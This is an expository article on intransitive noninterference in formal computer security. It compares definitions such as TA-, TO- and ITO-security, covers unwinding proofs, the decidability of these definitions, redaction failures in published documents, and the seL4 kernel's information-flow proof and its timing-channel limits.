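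"Pooling" could also mean observing together. The offices could not reconstruct the order afterwards, but two officials watching their screens side by side might see the first report appear before the second. Van der Meyden mentions this way of combining information, which treats the group as a single observer, and Chong and van der Meyden adopt it for their own analysis. In van der Meyden's version of the machine, the two downgraders together would then know the order, and L would know nothing they did not. In Eggert and colleagues' version they would not know it, because both screens always show 0. Watching side by side also requires a link between the offices that the policy does not include, so it is a weak reason for letting the system publish the order.

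Designers often split a component into smaller ones, and a system that follows the more detailed plan should also comply with the original. Van der Meyden showed that this holds for IP-security as well as TA-security. But there is little to gain from staying with IP-security, the weaker definition, because van der Meyden also showed that Rushby's standard method of proving it already proves TA-security.

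Purge-based definitions remained in use after the counterexample. *Noninterference with Local Policies* (2012) deals with policies whose arrows change from state to state, and builds on Leslie's extension of Rushby's *sources* function. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* criticises Leslie's definition because it is equivalent to Rushby's when the policy never changes, and so misclassifies the system with two downgraders.

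### Systems that behave unpredictably

So far, each action has led from a given state to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic system, the same actions can produce different observations. Examples include a channel that sometimes drops a message and an encryption unit that pads its messages with random numbers. Engelhardt and colleagues extended TA-security to such systems and found that it splits into several definitions.

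The basic one, nTA-security, compares sets of possible views. A domain's view is the history of its own actions and observations, with consecutive repeats of an observation merged into one. If two sequences of actions give domain u the same tree, the same set of views must be possible for u after either one.

Whether TA-security is defined on the latest observation or the whole view matters in nondeterministic systems, though not in deterministic ones. In one of Engelhardt and colleagues' examples, H must not influence L, and L acts twice. If H has done nothing, L sees 1 and then 2, or 2 and then 1. If H has acted first, L sees 1 both times or 2 both times. L's latest observation can be 1 or 2 in either case, so a definition based only on the latest observation would accept the system. But L can tell whether H has acted by remembering its first observation and comparing it with the second.

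Collusion is also a new problem. Suppose the policy keeps H, L1 and L2 completely apart, and L1 and L2 each end up with one random bit. The bits are equal if H has not acted and different if it has. Each bit can be 0 or 1 in both cases, so neither L1 nor L2 can learn anything alone, but if they compare bits outside the system, they learn whether H has acted. This cannot happen in a TA-secure deterministic system, because each domain's tree determines its view, so combining the views reveals nothing that combining the trees would not.

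Research on noninterference had mostly avoided the problem by studying policies with only two domains, High and Low, where Low has nobody to collude with. *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* (2016) attributes this to a presumption that larger policies could be reduced to the two-domain case, although nobody had studied the details carefully.

Engelhardt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of colluding group. A post-hoc coalition shares its records only after the run is over, like customers of a cloud server who get their results at the end. A runtime coalition shares everything at each step, so its members also know the order in which they acted. Protection against a runtime coalition doesn't guarantee protection against a post-hoc one, even though the runtime members know more, again because of the order of events.

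In one example system, two domains are not allowed to influence each other. If the first domain acts first, their final bits can be 00, 10 or 11. If the second acts first, they can be 00, 01 or 11. A post-hoc coalition that finds 10 can deduce that the first domain acted first, which its members could not learn from their combined trees, so the system fails the post-hoc definition. A runtime coalition already knew the order, so it learns nothing new from the bits, and the system passes the runtime definition.

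Another example satisfies the post-hoc definition but not the runtime one. When L2 acts, a bit that L1 observes may change at once. If the bit doesn't change then, a later action by the secret domain H may change it. A runtime coalition of L1 and L2 can see that the bit changed after L2's action rather than together with it, so it can infer that H acted. If L1 and L2 compare records only afterwards, they know that the bit changed and that L2 acted, but not whether the two happened together. A system exposed to both kinds of collusion has to satisfy both definitions.

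Each definition has a persistent version, which requires the property to hold from every reachable state, not just the initial one. A system can satisfy the non-persistent version even though H affects L. In Engelhardt and colleagues' example, there is a state from which H, by acting or not, influences whether L later sees 0 or 1. L still can't deduce what H did, because each outcome can come about in other ways. This may be acceptable if the missing arrow is meant to protect secrecy, but not if it is meant to protect integrity, because H has influenced what happens to L.

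In deterministic systems, all of these definitions coincide with TA-security. This suggests a way to avoid choosing between them, since *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* points out that adding a domain for the source of the randomness can often make a nondeterministic system deterministic. In the example with the two random bits, suppose a new domain C tosses the coin and has arrows to L1 and L2. Both see C's bit unless H acts, in which case L2 sees the opposite bit. For any given toss, L2's observation now depends on H but its tree does not, so the system fails ordinary TA-security, without any need to consider coalitions. The policy must now state who may learn the result of the toss.

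None of these definitions protects a secret that the system generates at random, such as an encryption key. The tree records actions but not their random results. An observer who learns the key may learn nothing about who did what, so a system that reveals the key can still satisfy nTA-security. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that a definition for such secrets could build on TO- and ITO-security, which account for what a domain has observed, but they leave that extension open.

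## The downgrader that forwards an unopened attachment

TA-security limits an observer to what its sources were permitted to know, whether or not they knew it. Van der Meyden gives the example of a downgrader D that receives an email attachment from H and forwards it to L without opening it, so D does not know what it is releasing. The system can still be TA-secure, because H has an arrow to D, so D's tree of permitted knowledge includes H's message as soon as H sends it.

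If D is a review office, forwarding an unopened attachment defeats its purpose, which is to have somebody look at a document before the public does. In *What, indeed, is intransitive noninterference?*, van der Meyden (2015) set out two stricter definitions that rule this out, TO-security and ITO-security. Under both, a domain can pass on only what it has observed, but they differ on whether the domain must have observed it before acting.

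### What a domain has observed

Both definitions use a domain's view, the history of its own actions and observations with consecutive repeats merged. In the formal version, ∘ adds an observation to the record unless it repeats the last entry:

view(ε, u) = obs(u, run(ε))

view(αa, u) = view(α, u) a obs(u, run(αa)), if dom(a) = u

view(αa, u) = view(α, u) ∘ obs(u, run(αa)), otherwise.

The function to, short for "transmission of information about observations", has the same pattern as ta, except that a domain that acts passes on its view instead of its tree:

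to(ε, u) = obs(u, run(ε))

to(αa, u) = (to(α, u), view(α, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) → u

to(αa, u) = to(α, u), otherwise.

A machine is TO-secure if, for every domain *u*, any two runs with the same *to* value for *u* give *u* the same observation.

Van der Meyden illustrates this with a small machine for a downgrader policy, H → D → L. H has one action, h, and D has one action, d. D and L each observe a bit that starts at 0. Both bits change to 1 when D performs d after H has performed h. H's action has no visible effect until D performs d.

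| | Run "d" | Run "h d" |
|---|---|---|
| D's view just before d | 0 | 0 |
| D's view just after d | 0 d 0 | 0 d 1 |
| L's final observation | 0 | 1 |

D's view before acting is the same in both runs, so L gets the same value from both:

to(d, L) = (0, 0, d) = to(h d, L).

L nevertheless observes 0 after one run and 1 after the other, so the machine is not TO-secure. When D acted, it could not tell whether H had done anything, so it can't have decided to release that information.

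ITO-security allows a domain to pass on what it learns through the action itself. The "I" stands for "immediate". The function ito is the same as to, except when a domain other than u acts and has an arrow to u. In that case u receives the acting domain's view after the action:

ito(αa, u) = (ito(α, u), view(αa, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) → u and dom(a) ≠ u.

When u itself acts, its value still contains only its view from before the action. The definition has to determine what u may observe next, so including that observation in the value would be circular.

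In the small machine, the two runs now give L different values:

ito(d, L) = (0, 0 d 0, d)

ito(h d, L) = (0, 0 d 1, d).

ITO-security therefore allows L's observations to differ between these two runs. The same holds for every other pair of runs in which L's bit differs. L's bit is 1 only if some d has followed an h, and that d puts a 1 into D's view, which L receives. If L's bit is still 0, D's view contains no 1. D's own bit depends only on the order of the actions h and d, which D may know, and H's observation never changes. The machine is therefore ITO-secure.

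### Auditing a release or controlling it

In the small machine, D learns about h at the same moment as L. Van der Meyden (2007), in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, concludes that this may count as security if D mainly needs to audit what passes from H to L, but not if D is supposed to control it. An office that gets a copy of every document as it goes out can raise the alarm and discipline the sender, but it can't stop the document from going out.

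Another of van der Meyden's machines avoids this problem by giving D two separate actions, one that tests whether H has performed h and one that transmits the result to L. L learns about h only if D has run the test, seen the result and then transmitted it. When D transmits, its view already contains what L is about to learn, so the machine is TO-secure. In the email example, the corresponding rule lets D forward an attachment only after opening it.

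TO-security does not require D to have meant to release everything it had seen. Eggert and colleagues present a flatter version of the definition that makes this easier to see. In it, L's observation may depend only on the purged sequence that P-security uses and on what each domain with an arrow to L had in its view up to and including that domain's last action. If D has read ten reports and then releases one, its view contains all ten, so a faulty server that publishes all ten at that point is still TO-secure. The server that published every report on file now fails the test, but only because it published reports that D had not read.

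### How the five definitions are ordered

For any given policy, each of the five definitions implies the next:

P-security ⇒ TO-security ⇒ ITO-security ⇒ TA-security ⇒ IP-security.

The flatter version explains why P-security implies TO-security. In a P-secure machine, the purged sequence alone determines what L observes, so the machine also satisfies TO-security, which allows L's observation to depend on views as well. TO-security implies ITO-security because a view taken after an action contains the view from before it, so two runs that give L the same value of ito also give L the same value of to.

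The step from ITO-security to TA-security takes a little more work, because views contain observations and trees contain only actions. But in an ITO-secure machine, observations depend only on earlier permitted actions. One can therefore work forward through a run and use L's tree to reconstruct every view that has reached L, so two runs with the same tree for L also have the same value of ito for L. The last implication is familiar from the comparison of purges and trees.

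None of the implications can be reversed. Three versions of one machine separate the first four definitions. In all three, L's bit changes to 1 when D performs d after an h, and they differ only in when D's bit changes. The system with two agencies and two release offices separates the last pair.

| Machine | P | TO | ITO | TA | IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's bit changes as soon as H performs h | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
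| D's bit changes only when D performs d | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| D's bit never changes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Two offices, and L learns the filing order | no | no | no | no | yes |

The unopened attachment belongs in the third row. D's bit never changes, so D's view is "0 d 0" whether or not H has acted, but L still observes the difference.

If the policy is transitive, all five definitions are equivalent, because P-security and IP-security, the first and last in the chain, then coincide, and the other three lie between them.

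### Roscoe and Goldsmith's test for determinism

Roscoe and Goldsmith tried to use Haigh and Young's definition, which Rushby had endorsed, to reason about downgraders. After failing, they rejected the definition and proposed to define security through determinism instead.

They worked in CSP, a notation for processes that interact through events. CSP treats both actions, such as "H files a report", and observations, such as "L's screen shows 1", as events. To test the system for L, one replaces the users of all domains that have no arrow to L with a process called Chaos, which may at any point perform any of those users' events or stop for good. One then hides those events. The system is secure for L if what remains is deterministic in L's events, meaning that there is no history of visible events after which one of L's events can sometimes happen and sometimes not.

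If a hidden user can influence L, the unpredictability of Chaos will make what L can do unpredictable too. Suppose H must not influence L, but L's screen shows 0 until H acts and 1 afterwards. Before any visible event has occurred, the event "L's screen shows 1" is possible if Chaos has performed H's action and impossible if it has not, so the system fails the test.

Under the policy H → D → L, D's events stay visible because D has an arrow to L. The result depends on whether the visible history includes D's observations, as van der Meyden found when he translated state machines into CSP in two ways.

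One translation treats each observation as an event that may or may not happen in a given state. Some histories therefore contain D's action d but no record of what D saw. After such a history, L must see the same thing whether or not H has acted, even if D already knew that H had acted. This makes the test equivalent to P-security.

In the other translation, each action is followed immediately by its output, so the history always includes what D saw as a result. This needs a variant of the test in which hidden users can't block outputs. Roscoe and Goldsmith had said it was clear how to define such a variant but did not write it out, and van der Meyden supplied a definition. The variant allows L to see something different after "D performs d and sees 1" than after "D performs d and sees 0". It is equivalent to ITO-security.

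Roscoe and Goldsmith's treatment of downgraders relies on the stricter test. To let anything through, they had to assume that the name of D's action contains the content it releases. Van der Meyden considers this a very strong assumption, but it has advantages. If D's action is "publish the sentence 'The bridge is closed'", L can see the sentence even in a P-secure system, because the purge keeps D's action and the action determines what L sees. The faulty server fails the test because it publishes text that D's action does not name. Forwarding an unopened attachment also fails, because D's action is named "forward" whatever the file contains.

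The drawback is that D has to enter everything it releases, as if it were retyping the document. An action such as "publish file 17" is no longer enough, because what L reads would depend on what H had put into file 17. This may be acceptable for a press officer who issues short statements, but hardly for an office that releases thousands of pages. The rule is also no longer only about where information may be released, since every action of D now specifies what is released.

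### Showing the downgrader less

Van der Meyden showed that, as one would expect, letting users see less never makes a system less secure under P-, TA- or IP-security, but that it can under TO- or ITO-security.

His example starts from the machine in which D's bit changes as soon as H performs h. D's view before acting is "0 1" if H has acted and "0" if it has not, so D's view shows what it is about to release, and the machine is TO-secure. He then makes D's observation the same in every state and changes nothing else. L still observes 1 after "h d" and 0 after "d", but D's view is the same in both runs, before and after it acts. The machine is now neither TO-secure nor ITO-secure, although no domain observes more than it did before.

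The definitions differ in how they limit what L may learn. Purges and trees contain only actions, so blanking a screen doesn't change the limit. The functions *to* and *ito* contain the observations of L's sources, so blanking D's screen lowers the limit for L. Van der Meyden describes this as a kind of lower bound on information, because the sender must have observed whatever the recipient can observe.

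He also gave a condition under which a reduction does no harm. Roughly, each domain must still be able to reconstruct its old view from its new one. Information may appear at a different point in the view, but it must not disappear.

This matters for offices that try to limit how many people read a secret. Suppose a review office hides the names of informants from its own release officer. If the system removes the names from the officer's screen but not from the published version, the public learns names that the officer never saw. TA-security permits this because the officer was entitled to know the names and performed the release.

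### Black boxes over text that is still in the file

Officials have made this mistake with published documents. In 2005, the US-led force in Iraq published its report on the death of Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer whom American soldiers had shot near Baghdad. Black boxes covered the classified passages, but the text beneath them was still in the file. Readers copied it into another program and recovered the hidden passages, including the names of soldiers. Later that year, the US National Security Agency warned in guidance that covering text with black rectangles works on paper but generally not in files distributed electronically.

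The fault has persisted. In December 2025, the Guardian reported that readers had uncovered blacked-out passages in some of the files the US Department of Justice had published on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They could read some passages just by copying the text and pasting it into a word processor.

TO-security usually allows such releases, even though the public sees text that was hidden on the official's screen. An official who blacks out a passage has usually read it first, so the passage is already in the official's view and the public may learn it. The definition requires D to have seen the information, but D need not know that it is going out.

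The result changes if the policy treats the office as two domains, an editor who covers the passages and a publisher who receives the covered file and puts it on the website:

H → Editor → Publisher → L.

The publisher's view contains only the black boxes, so it is the same whatever text is beneath them. The public can read the text, so the system is neither TO-secure nor ITO-secure. It can still be TA-secure, because the publisher was permitted to know everything the editor knew.

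Van der Meyden proved that under all five definitions, a system that complies with a more detailed policy also complies with the original. The redaction case shows that the converse doesn't hold for TO-security, since an office that passes as a single domain can fail once the policy separates the people inside it. The more detailed policy is probably better for a human review office, because it tests compliance by what the last person before the release could see.

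A system can meet this stricter requirement by building the public version only from what the publisher sees. Printing the covered pages and scanning the printout does this, because a scanner can't pick up text that isn't on the paper.

### Components that need not read what they carry

Encrypting a message does not require knowing what it means, and neither does relaying a sealed packet. A component that does either applies a fixed rule, and an engineer can verify this even if the component displays nothing to anyone. Chong and van der Meyden derive the security of several whole systems from TA-security and their limits on what may pass along an arrow, without any rule about what the components have observed.

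The weaker definitions have practical advantages too. A designer can remove information from any screen without having to recheck TA-security. An algorithm can also check TA- and IP-security, while Eggert and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide TO- or ITO-security for every finite-state system.

Still, the encryption unit is a weaker argument against TO-security than it first appears, because TO-security requires a component to observe information, not to understand it. The modeller decides what a component observes. If Crypto's observations include the contents of its input buffer, then every message it encrypts is in its view. Van der Meyden proved a general result for systems that control which domains may read and write which objects. If these permissions fit the policy, and each domain observes the full contents of everything it may read, the system is TO-secure. The two definitions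 differ only when a domain may read something but does not see it, as with the unopened attachment.

This gap rarely matters when the downgrader is a device, so TA-security with a verified local policy is enough. If the policy allows the flow because a person judges what to release, the gap matters a great deal and TO-security is the better requirement. ITO-security suits a domain that only has to keep a record of what went out.

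Even TO-security doesn't guarantee that a human reviewer knows what is being released. Suppose the attachment is encrypted and L has the key. D opens the file, sees meaningless characters and forwards it. Different messages produce different characters, so D's view differs too, and TO-security allows L to read the message even though D couldn't. To prevent this, D needs a local policy of refusing any file that it can't read.

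## Proving the property: Rushby's four-register machine and the seL4 kernel

All five definitions compare what a domain observes over every possible run, and even a machine with a single action has infinitely many runs, so testing can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. Unwinding is a proof method that replaces the condition on whole runs with conditions on single steps, which a person or a program can check one action at a time. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in 1984 for the ordinary purge. Rushby adapted it to the intransitive purge and used a small machine to compare his version with an earlier one.

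### Four domains and three registers

The machine has the domains U, V, W and X and the registers u, v and x, which all start at 0. Its policy is U → W, V → W and W → X, so information from U or V can reach X only through W. Each domain has one action:

- U sets u to 1.
- V sets v to 2.
- W sets x to u + v.
- X reads x.

In an insecure variant, X reads u + v directly and everything else stays the same. Three runs show the difference.

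| Run | (u, v, x) when X reads | X reads x | Variant: X reads u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| U V W X | (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| U W V X | (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| U V X | (1, 2, 0) | 0 | 3 |

The two machines give the same results in the first run, because W has released everything by the time X reads. In the second, V acts after W, so the intransitive purge for X deletes V's action and leaves "U W X". The original machine gives 1 for both the full and the purged run, but the variant gives 3 for the full run and 1 for the purged one. In the third run W never acts, so the purge leaves only X's reading. The original gives 0 for both the full and the purged run, but the variant gives 3 for the full run and 0 for the purged one.

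### Checking one step at a time

The prover first decides, for each domain p, which pairs of states look alike to p. The notation s ~p t means that s and t look alike to p, and step(s, a) is the state reached by taking action a in state s. Each ~p must be an equivalence relation, so if r ~p s and s ~p t, then r ~p t.

For this machine, Rushby compares registers. Two states look alike to U if they agree on u, to V if they agree on v, to W if they agree on both u and v, and to X if they agree on x. The machine is IP-secure if the relations satisfy three conditions for all states s and t, all actions a and all domains p:

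1. Output consistency: if s ~p t, then obs(p, s) = obs(p, t).
2. Weak step consistency: if s ~p t and s ~dom(a) t, then step(s, a) ~p step(t, a).
3. Local respect: if dom(a) has no arrow to p, then s ~p step(s, a).

Output consistency holds because X is the only domain that reads anything, and it reads the register that ~X compares.

Local respect holds because each domain's actions are visible only to domains it has an arrow to. U's action changes only u, which is visible to U and W, and U has an arrow to both. The same is true of V and its register. W's action changes only x, which is visible to X, and W has an arrow to X. X's action changes nothing.

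Weak step consistency is easy to check for U and V, because they write constants. After U's action, u is 1 in both states and the other registers are unchanged. The interesting case is W's action as X sees it. If s and t look alike to W, they agree on u and v, so W writes the same sum into x in both. In general, the condition allows an action to change what p sees, but the change can depend only on what p and the acting domain saw before the action.

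The proof fails for the insecure variant, whichever relations the prover chooses. U has no arrow to X, so local respect requires the initial state and the state after U acts to look the same to X. Output consistency then requires X to read the same number in both states, but X reads 0 in the initial state and 1 after U acts.

### Why the three conditions are enough

Rushby's proof compares two copies of the machine. One performs a run α and the other performs only ipurge(α, p). At the start, the copies look the same to every domain in sources(α, p), the set of domains from which a chain of permitted influences leads to p. The proof shows that after each action of α, the copies still look the same to every domain in sources(α′, p), where α′ is the rest of the run.

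If the purge keeps an action, both copies perform it. The acting domain is itself a source, so the copies look alike to it, and by weak step consistency they still look alike to the remaining sources after the action. If the purge deletes the action, only the first copy performs it. The acting domain then has no arrow to any remaining source, so by local respect none of them sees a change. At the end of the run, p is the only remaining source and the copies look alike to it, so by output consistency p observes the same thing in both.

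IP-security follows when both copies start in the initial state. But the argument works for any two starting states that look alike to the sources, so it proves a stronger property, later called noninfluence. Noninfluence combines noninterference, which hides secret actions, with nonleakage, which hides secret values already in memory.

Suppose u starts as 5 in one copy of the register machine and 7 in the other. The two states look alike to X. Noninfluence guarantees that X reads the same thing in both copies as long as W doesn't act. Once W acts, X may learn the difference, because W is allowed to read u. An operating system needs noninfluence as well, since most of its users' secrets are files and keys in memory, and whether somebody performed an action often matters less.

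### The trouble with Haigh and Young's theorem

Haigh and Young had published their own unwinding theorem for intransitive policies. It keeps the step consistency condition used for transitive policies, which requires that s ~p t alone imply step(s, a) ~p step(t, a).

With Rushby's relations, the register machine violates this condition. The states (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0) look alike to X because x is 0 in both. After W's action, x is 0 in the first and 3 in the second. To satisfy the condition, ~X must also depend on u and v. But then U's action changes what X sees, and local respect fails.

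Haigh and Young replaced local respect with the condition that an action must make no visible difference to p if it is "purgeable" with respect to p. Rushby objected that this has no clear meaning. Whether the purge deletes an action depends on what happens later in the run, and the condition doesn't mention a run. Haigh and Young's proof was only a sketch and did not settle the question.

However its condition is read, Haigh and Young's theorem either rejects the secure register machine or accepts the insecure variant, in which X reads the sum u + v. Suppose that some relation ~X satisfies output consistency and ordinary step consistency on the secure machine, and that s ~X t. By step consistency, the two states still look alike to X after W's action, so x has the same value in both. That value is u + v, so s and t must already have agreed on u + v. The same relation therefore satisfies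 output consistency on the insecure variant. The two machines make the same steps, so any condition on steps holds for both or for neither.

Rushby thought the theorem was probably false, or true only for a very small class of systems. Because earlier attempts had failed, he also checked his own proof with EHDM, a program that verifies each logical step. When he learnt that Haigh and Young's machine model differed slightly from his, he changed the definitions and reran all the proofs, and only one needed a small adjustment. He noted that even a routine check for mismatched definitions would have exposed the gap in Haigh and Young's condition.

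### Reading the policy off a table of permissions

Unwinding still requires finding suitable relations. Rushby showed that, for systems that control access to memory, these relations can be defined from the permissions. The state consists of named storage locations, and a table lists which locations each domain may read and which it may write. Two states look alike to a domain if they agree on every location that the domain may read.

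The mechanism that enforces the table must satisfy three assumptions:

1. What a domain observes depends only on locations it may read.
2. If an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations that the acting domain may read.
3. An action changes only locations that the acting domain may write.

The second assumption applies only to locations that the action changes, because a domain may be able to write to a location it can't read. Two states that look alike to the domain may already differ at that location, and an action that doesn't change the location won't remove the difference.

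Under these assumptions, the system is secure if u → v holds whenever u may write a location that v may read. Checking this for the register machine takes three lines.

| Register | Who may write it | Who may read it | Arrows needed between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | U | U, W | U → W |
| v | V | V, W | V → W |
| x | W | X | W → X |

The policy contains all three arrows. In the insecure variant, X must be able to read u and v, which would also require U → X and V → X, and the policy contains neither.

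Rushby's corresponding theorem for the ordinary purge also requires that if u → v, then v may read everything u may read. In a pipeline A → B → C, this would let C read everything A can, so A could keep no secrets from C. The intransitive theorem doesn't need this condition, because weak step consistency accounts for what the acting domain can read.

The theorem assumes that the permissions never change. Many real systems have actions that grant or withdraw permissions, and the table of permissions can then carry information. In Bell and La Padula's model for the Multics operating system, two of the actions that changed permissions were known to allow insecure flows, because the model did not treat the table as something a user could read or write. For such systems, Rushby advised using the unwinding theorem directly to verify each action that changes permissions.

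### What unwinding proves, and what it misses

Rushby believed that his theorem was the strongest possible. He proved that it was sound (every system that satisfies its conditions is secure) but not that it was complete (every secure system satisfies them). *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* credits van der Meyden with explaining why it isn't complete. Because the conditions guarantee TA-security, they can't be complete for the weaker IP-security, and no choice of relations will satisfy them for the two release offices.

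The conditions are complete for TA-security only when applied to a system's unfolding, a machine that behaves in the same way but also records every action so far in its state. Eggert and colleagues explain that a TA-secure system always has suitable relations on its unfolding, but may have none on the original machine.

An off switch is enough to cause this. In a machine with the policy H → D → L, L's screen shows 0 until H has performed h and D has then performed d, and shows 1 afterwards. L's action l switches the machine off permanently, after which L's screen always shows 0 and the machine keeps no record of what happened before. H and D always see 0. The machine is TA-secure because L's tree of permitted knowledge shows whether L has used the switch and what H did before each d, and these facts determine L's screen.

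Unwinding nevertheless fails. L has no arrow to D, so local respect requires every state to look the same to D as the state after L switches the machine off. There is only one off state, so the initial state and the state after h both look like it to D, and therefore look like each other. They also look alike to L, because H has no arrow to L. Weak step consistency then requires the states after "d" and "h d" to look alike to L, but L's screen shows 0 after one and 1 after the other.

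On the unfolded machine, the off state after "h l" is different from the off state after "l", so the chain of comparisons breaks. A prover can use this by adding a record of past actions to the model for the proof. The record doesn't change what anyone observes, but the relations can refer to it.

Eggert and colleagues found conditions that work on the original machine. For IP-security, they use a separate relation for each pair of an observer p and a domain q that has no arrow to p. Each relation treats the states before and after any action by q as alike. If two states are alike, p must observe the same thing in both, and they must stay alike when a domain with no arrow from q performs the same action in both. Such relations exist exactly when the system is IP-secure. This works because every insecure system has a counterexample in which a single action by q changes what p observes, even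 though no domain with an arrow from q acts afterwards.

A similar set of relations covers the order of events. These relations compare the states after "a b" and "b a", where neither acting domain may influence the other and at least one has no arrow to the observer. The two states must stay alike until an action by a domain that has arrows from both. A system is TA-secure exactly when it has both kinds of relations.

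### Which definitions an algorithm can check

These conditions also give an algorithm for finding leaks in machines with finitely many states. It starts with the pairs of states that must look alike and adds every pair that follows from them. If the observer can tell the two states in any pair apart, the algorithm reports a leak and returns two runs that the observer can distinguish but shouldn't be able to.

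The number of steps grows modestly with the size of the machine. In the table, d is the number of domains, a the number of actions and n the number of states. The formulas leave out constant factors and one factor that grows so slowly it is constant in practice. The register machine has four domains, four actions and nine reachable states.

| Definition | Steps | For the register machine |
|---|---|---|
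| P-security | d × a × n | 144 |
| IP-security | d² × a × n | 576 |
| TA-security | d³ × a × n | 2,304 |

All three are polynomial. The earlier procedure for IP-security, by Hadj-Alouane and colleagues, had a doubly exponential bound of 2^(n × 2^d). For the register machine this is 2^144, a 44-digit number. Pinsky claimed a polynomial procedure in 1995, but Eggert and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The relation the procedure constructs may violate output consistency when the policy is intransitive.

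The bounds depend on n, the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten 32-bit registers have 2^320 possible states. Eggert and colleagues suggest representing sets of states by formulas, as other verification tools do, but expect the performance to be unpredictable. The algorithms suit small models of a design, but for a whole kernel, someone still has to find the relations and prove the conditions.

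No algorithm can decide whether a system is TO-secure or ITO-secure, even for a fixed policy with four domains. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The problem is to determine, given two lists of words, whether some sequence of positions spells the same text from both lists. If the first list is "a, ba" and the second is "ab, a", positions 1 and 2 give "aba" from both.

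Eggert and colleagues turn any such instance into a machine with the policy A → C, A → D, B → C and C → D. Domain A types letters. B chooses one of the two lists and names positions in it, and C sees each position that fits the letters. If everything fitted, D learns which list B chose when C declares the text complete.

B has no arrow to D, so D may learn B's choice only if it follows from what A and C have seen. If some text and sequence of positions fit both lists, A and C can have the same views whichever list B chose. D still learns the choice, so the machine isn't TO-secure. If no such text and sequence exist, the letters and positions determine which list B chose, and the machine is TO-secure. An algorithm that decides TO-security would therefore solve Post's problem.

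No simple set of unwinding conditions can therefore be both sound and complete for TO-security, because an algorithm could check such conditions on any finite machine. Designers of systems with a human reviewer have the greatest need for TO-security, and they must instead rely on sufficient conditions, such as showing each domain everything it may read. The result also limits a claim by Roscoe and Goldsmith, who had informally described algorithms for their own definition. One version of that definition is equivalent to ITO-security, so Eggert and colleagues conclude that the claim can apply only to the other version, which is equivalent to P-security.

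### Splitting a component into parts

A proof about a design with a few large components would be of little use if it did not apply to the more detailed design that engineers build. Van der Meyden therefore defined when one policy refines another. Each domain of the detailed policy belongs to exactly one domain of the original, and every original domain has at least one part. If the detailed policy has an arrow between parts of two different domains, the original must have an arrow between those domains. Arrows between parts of the same domain are always permitted.

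In an example, van der Meyden splits the secret side H of a freedom-of-information office into two users, H1 and H2, and a database, and the public side L into two users, L1 and L2. H1 and H2 can reach the public only through the database and then the downgrader D. Under all five definitions, a system that complies with this detailed policy also complies with the original one. Refining a refinement produces another refinement of the original policy, so designers can work in stages.

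One could treat U and V in the register machine as parts of a single domain, Source, with the policy Source → W → X. The proof for the four domains also covers this simpler policy, but a proof for the simpler policy wouldn't cover the original, because the simpler policy allows U and V to influence each other.

Van der Meyden proved a similar result for tables of permissions, which can be refined along with the policy. He also let permissions differ between actions in the same domain. For example, a database's "search" command may read locations that its "report" command may not.

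In an approach called MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security), designers use a system's arrows and local policies to argue that the whole system is secure, as with the encryption controller. When the components share a computer, something must enforce the arrows. This is usually a separation kernel, which gives each component its own partition and allows only the specified communication between partitions. The kernel handles every partition's data, so a single fault in it can add an arrow that isn't in the design.

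### The seL4 proof

The most thorough attempt to rule out such faults concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel provides only an operating system's most basic functions, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) presented what they believed to be the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. Unlike earlier kernel proofs, it applies to the code itself, the 8,830 lines of C that implement seL4, so a programming error in those lines can't invalidate it.

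The seL4 proof establishes a variant of intransitive noninterference. The slide deck *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* uses an example with four partitions: Internet, Malware Filter, Audit and Work. A natural policy would let files pass from Internet to Work only through Malware Filter. Blocking the direct flow from Internet to Work protects Work's integrity.

Rushby's machine needs several changes before it can describe a kernel. In his model every action belongs to a fixed domain, and any domain may act at any time. In a kernel, the scheduler decides which partition runs, and the same event, such as a timer tick, can belong to different partitions depending on which one is running.

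The scheduler can also leak information. If the kernel runs X whenever U is idle, how often X runs reveals how busy U is, even if the two share no memory. Treating the scheduler as a trusted domain would make the leak worse. The scheduler needs an arrow to X because it determines when X runs. If U also had an arrow to the scheduler, there would be a permitted path from U to X, and every switch between partitions would count as a release of everything U had done so far.

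The arrows must therefore run only from the scheduler to the partitions, and nothing a partition does may affect which partition runs next. The verified configuration of seL4 achieves this by giving the partitions turns on a fixed schedule. This wastes processor time, because when a partition has nothing to do, the rest of its turn can't go to another.

A second difficulty is that proofs about kernels usually go through an abstract specification, which describes what the kernel does without the details of the code. A specification often leaves choices open, such as which free block of memory the kernel returns. The C code could choose the block based on a secret and still satisfy the specification. A proof of noninterference for the specification therefore carries over to the code only if it also rules out such choices. The seL4 team developed sound and complete unwinding conditions for their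 version of the property for kernels, and proof rules for checking these conditions across the whole implementation.

The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the kernel's startup code and its assembly code are correct. In their overview of seL4's verification, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's binary correctly implements the C program, which removes most of the need to trust the compiler. They also describe proofs that the C code is functionally correct and that the kernel enforces its access controls, and an analysis of the longest time the binary can take to run.

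None of these proofs covers the local policies of the programs in the partitions, such as what Malware Filter checks before it passes a file on.

### Timing

According to the same slides, the theorem applies to systems with a single processor core and doesn't cover timing channels. The observations in its model don't include how long an operation takes.

The gap matters because partitions that share no memory still share the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Suppose X fills the cache with its data before its turn ends. During the next turn, U either reads a lot of memory, which pushes X's data out of the cache, or does nothing. When X runs again, it times how long its data takes to read. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0, so U can send X one bit per turn. The fixed schedule doesn't prevent this, and its regular turns may make the signal easier to read.

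In terms of unwinding, the cache is a location that both U and X can write and, by measuring time, read. A model that included it would need the arrow U → X. To avoid that arrow, the kernel would have to give each partition its own part of the cache or empty the cache at every switch. Emptying the cache takes longer when it contains changed data that the processor must first write back to memory, so every switch would also have to take a fixed time, long enough for the worst case. These measures are called time protection.

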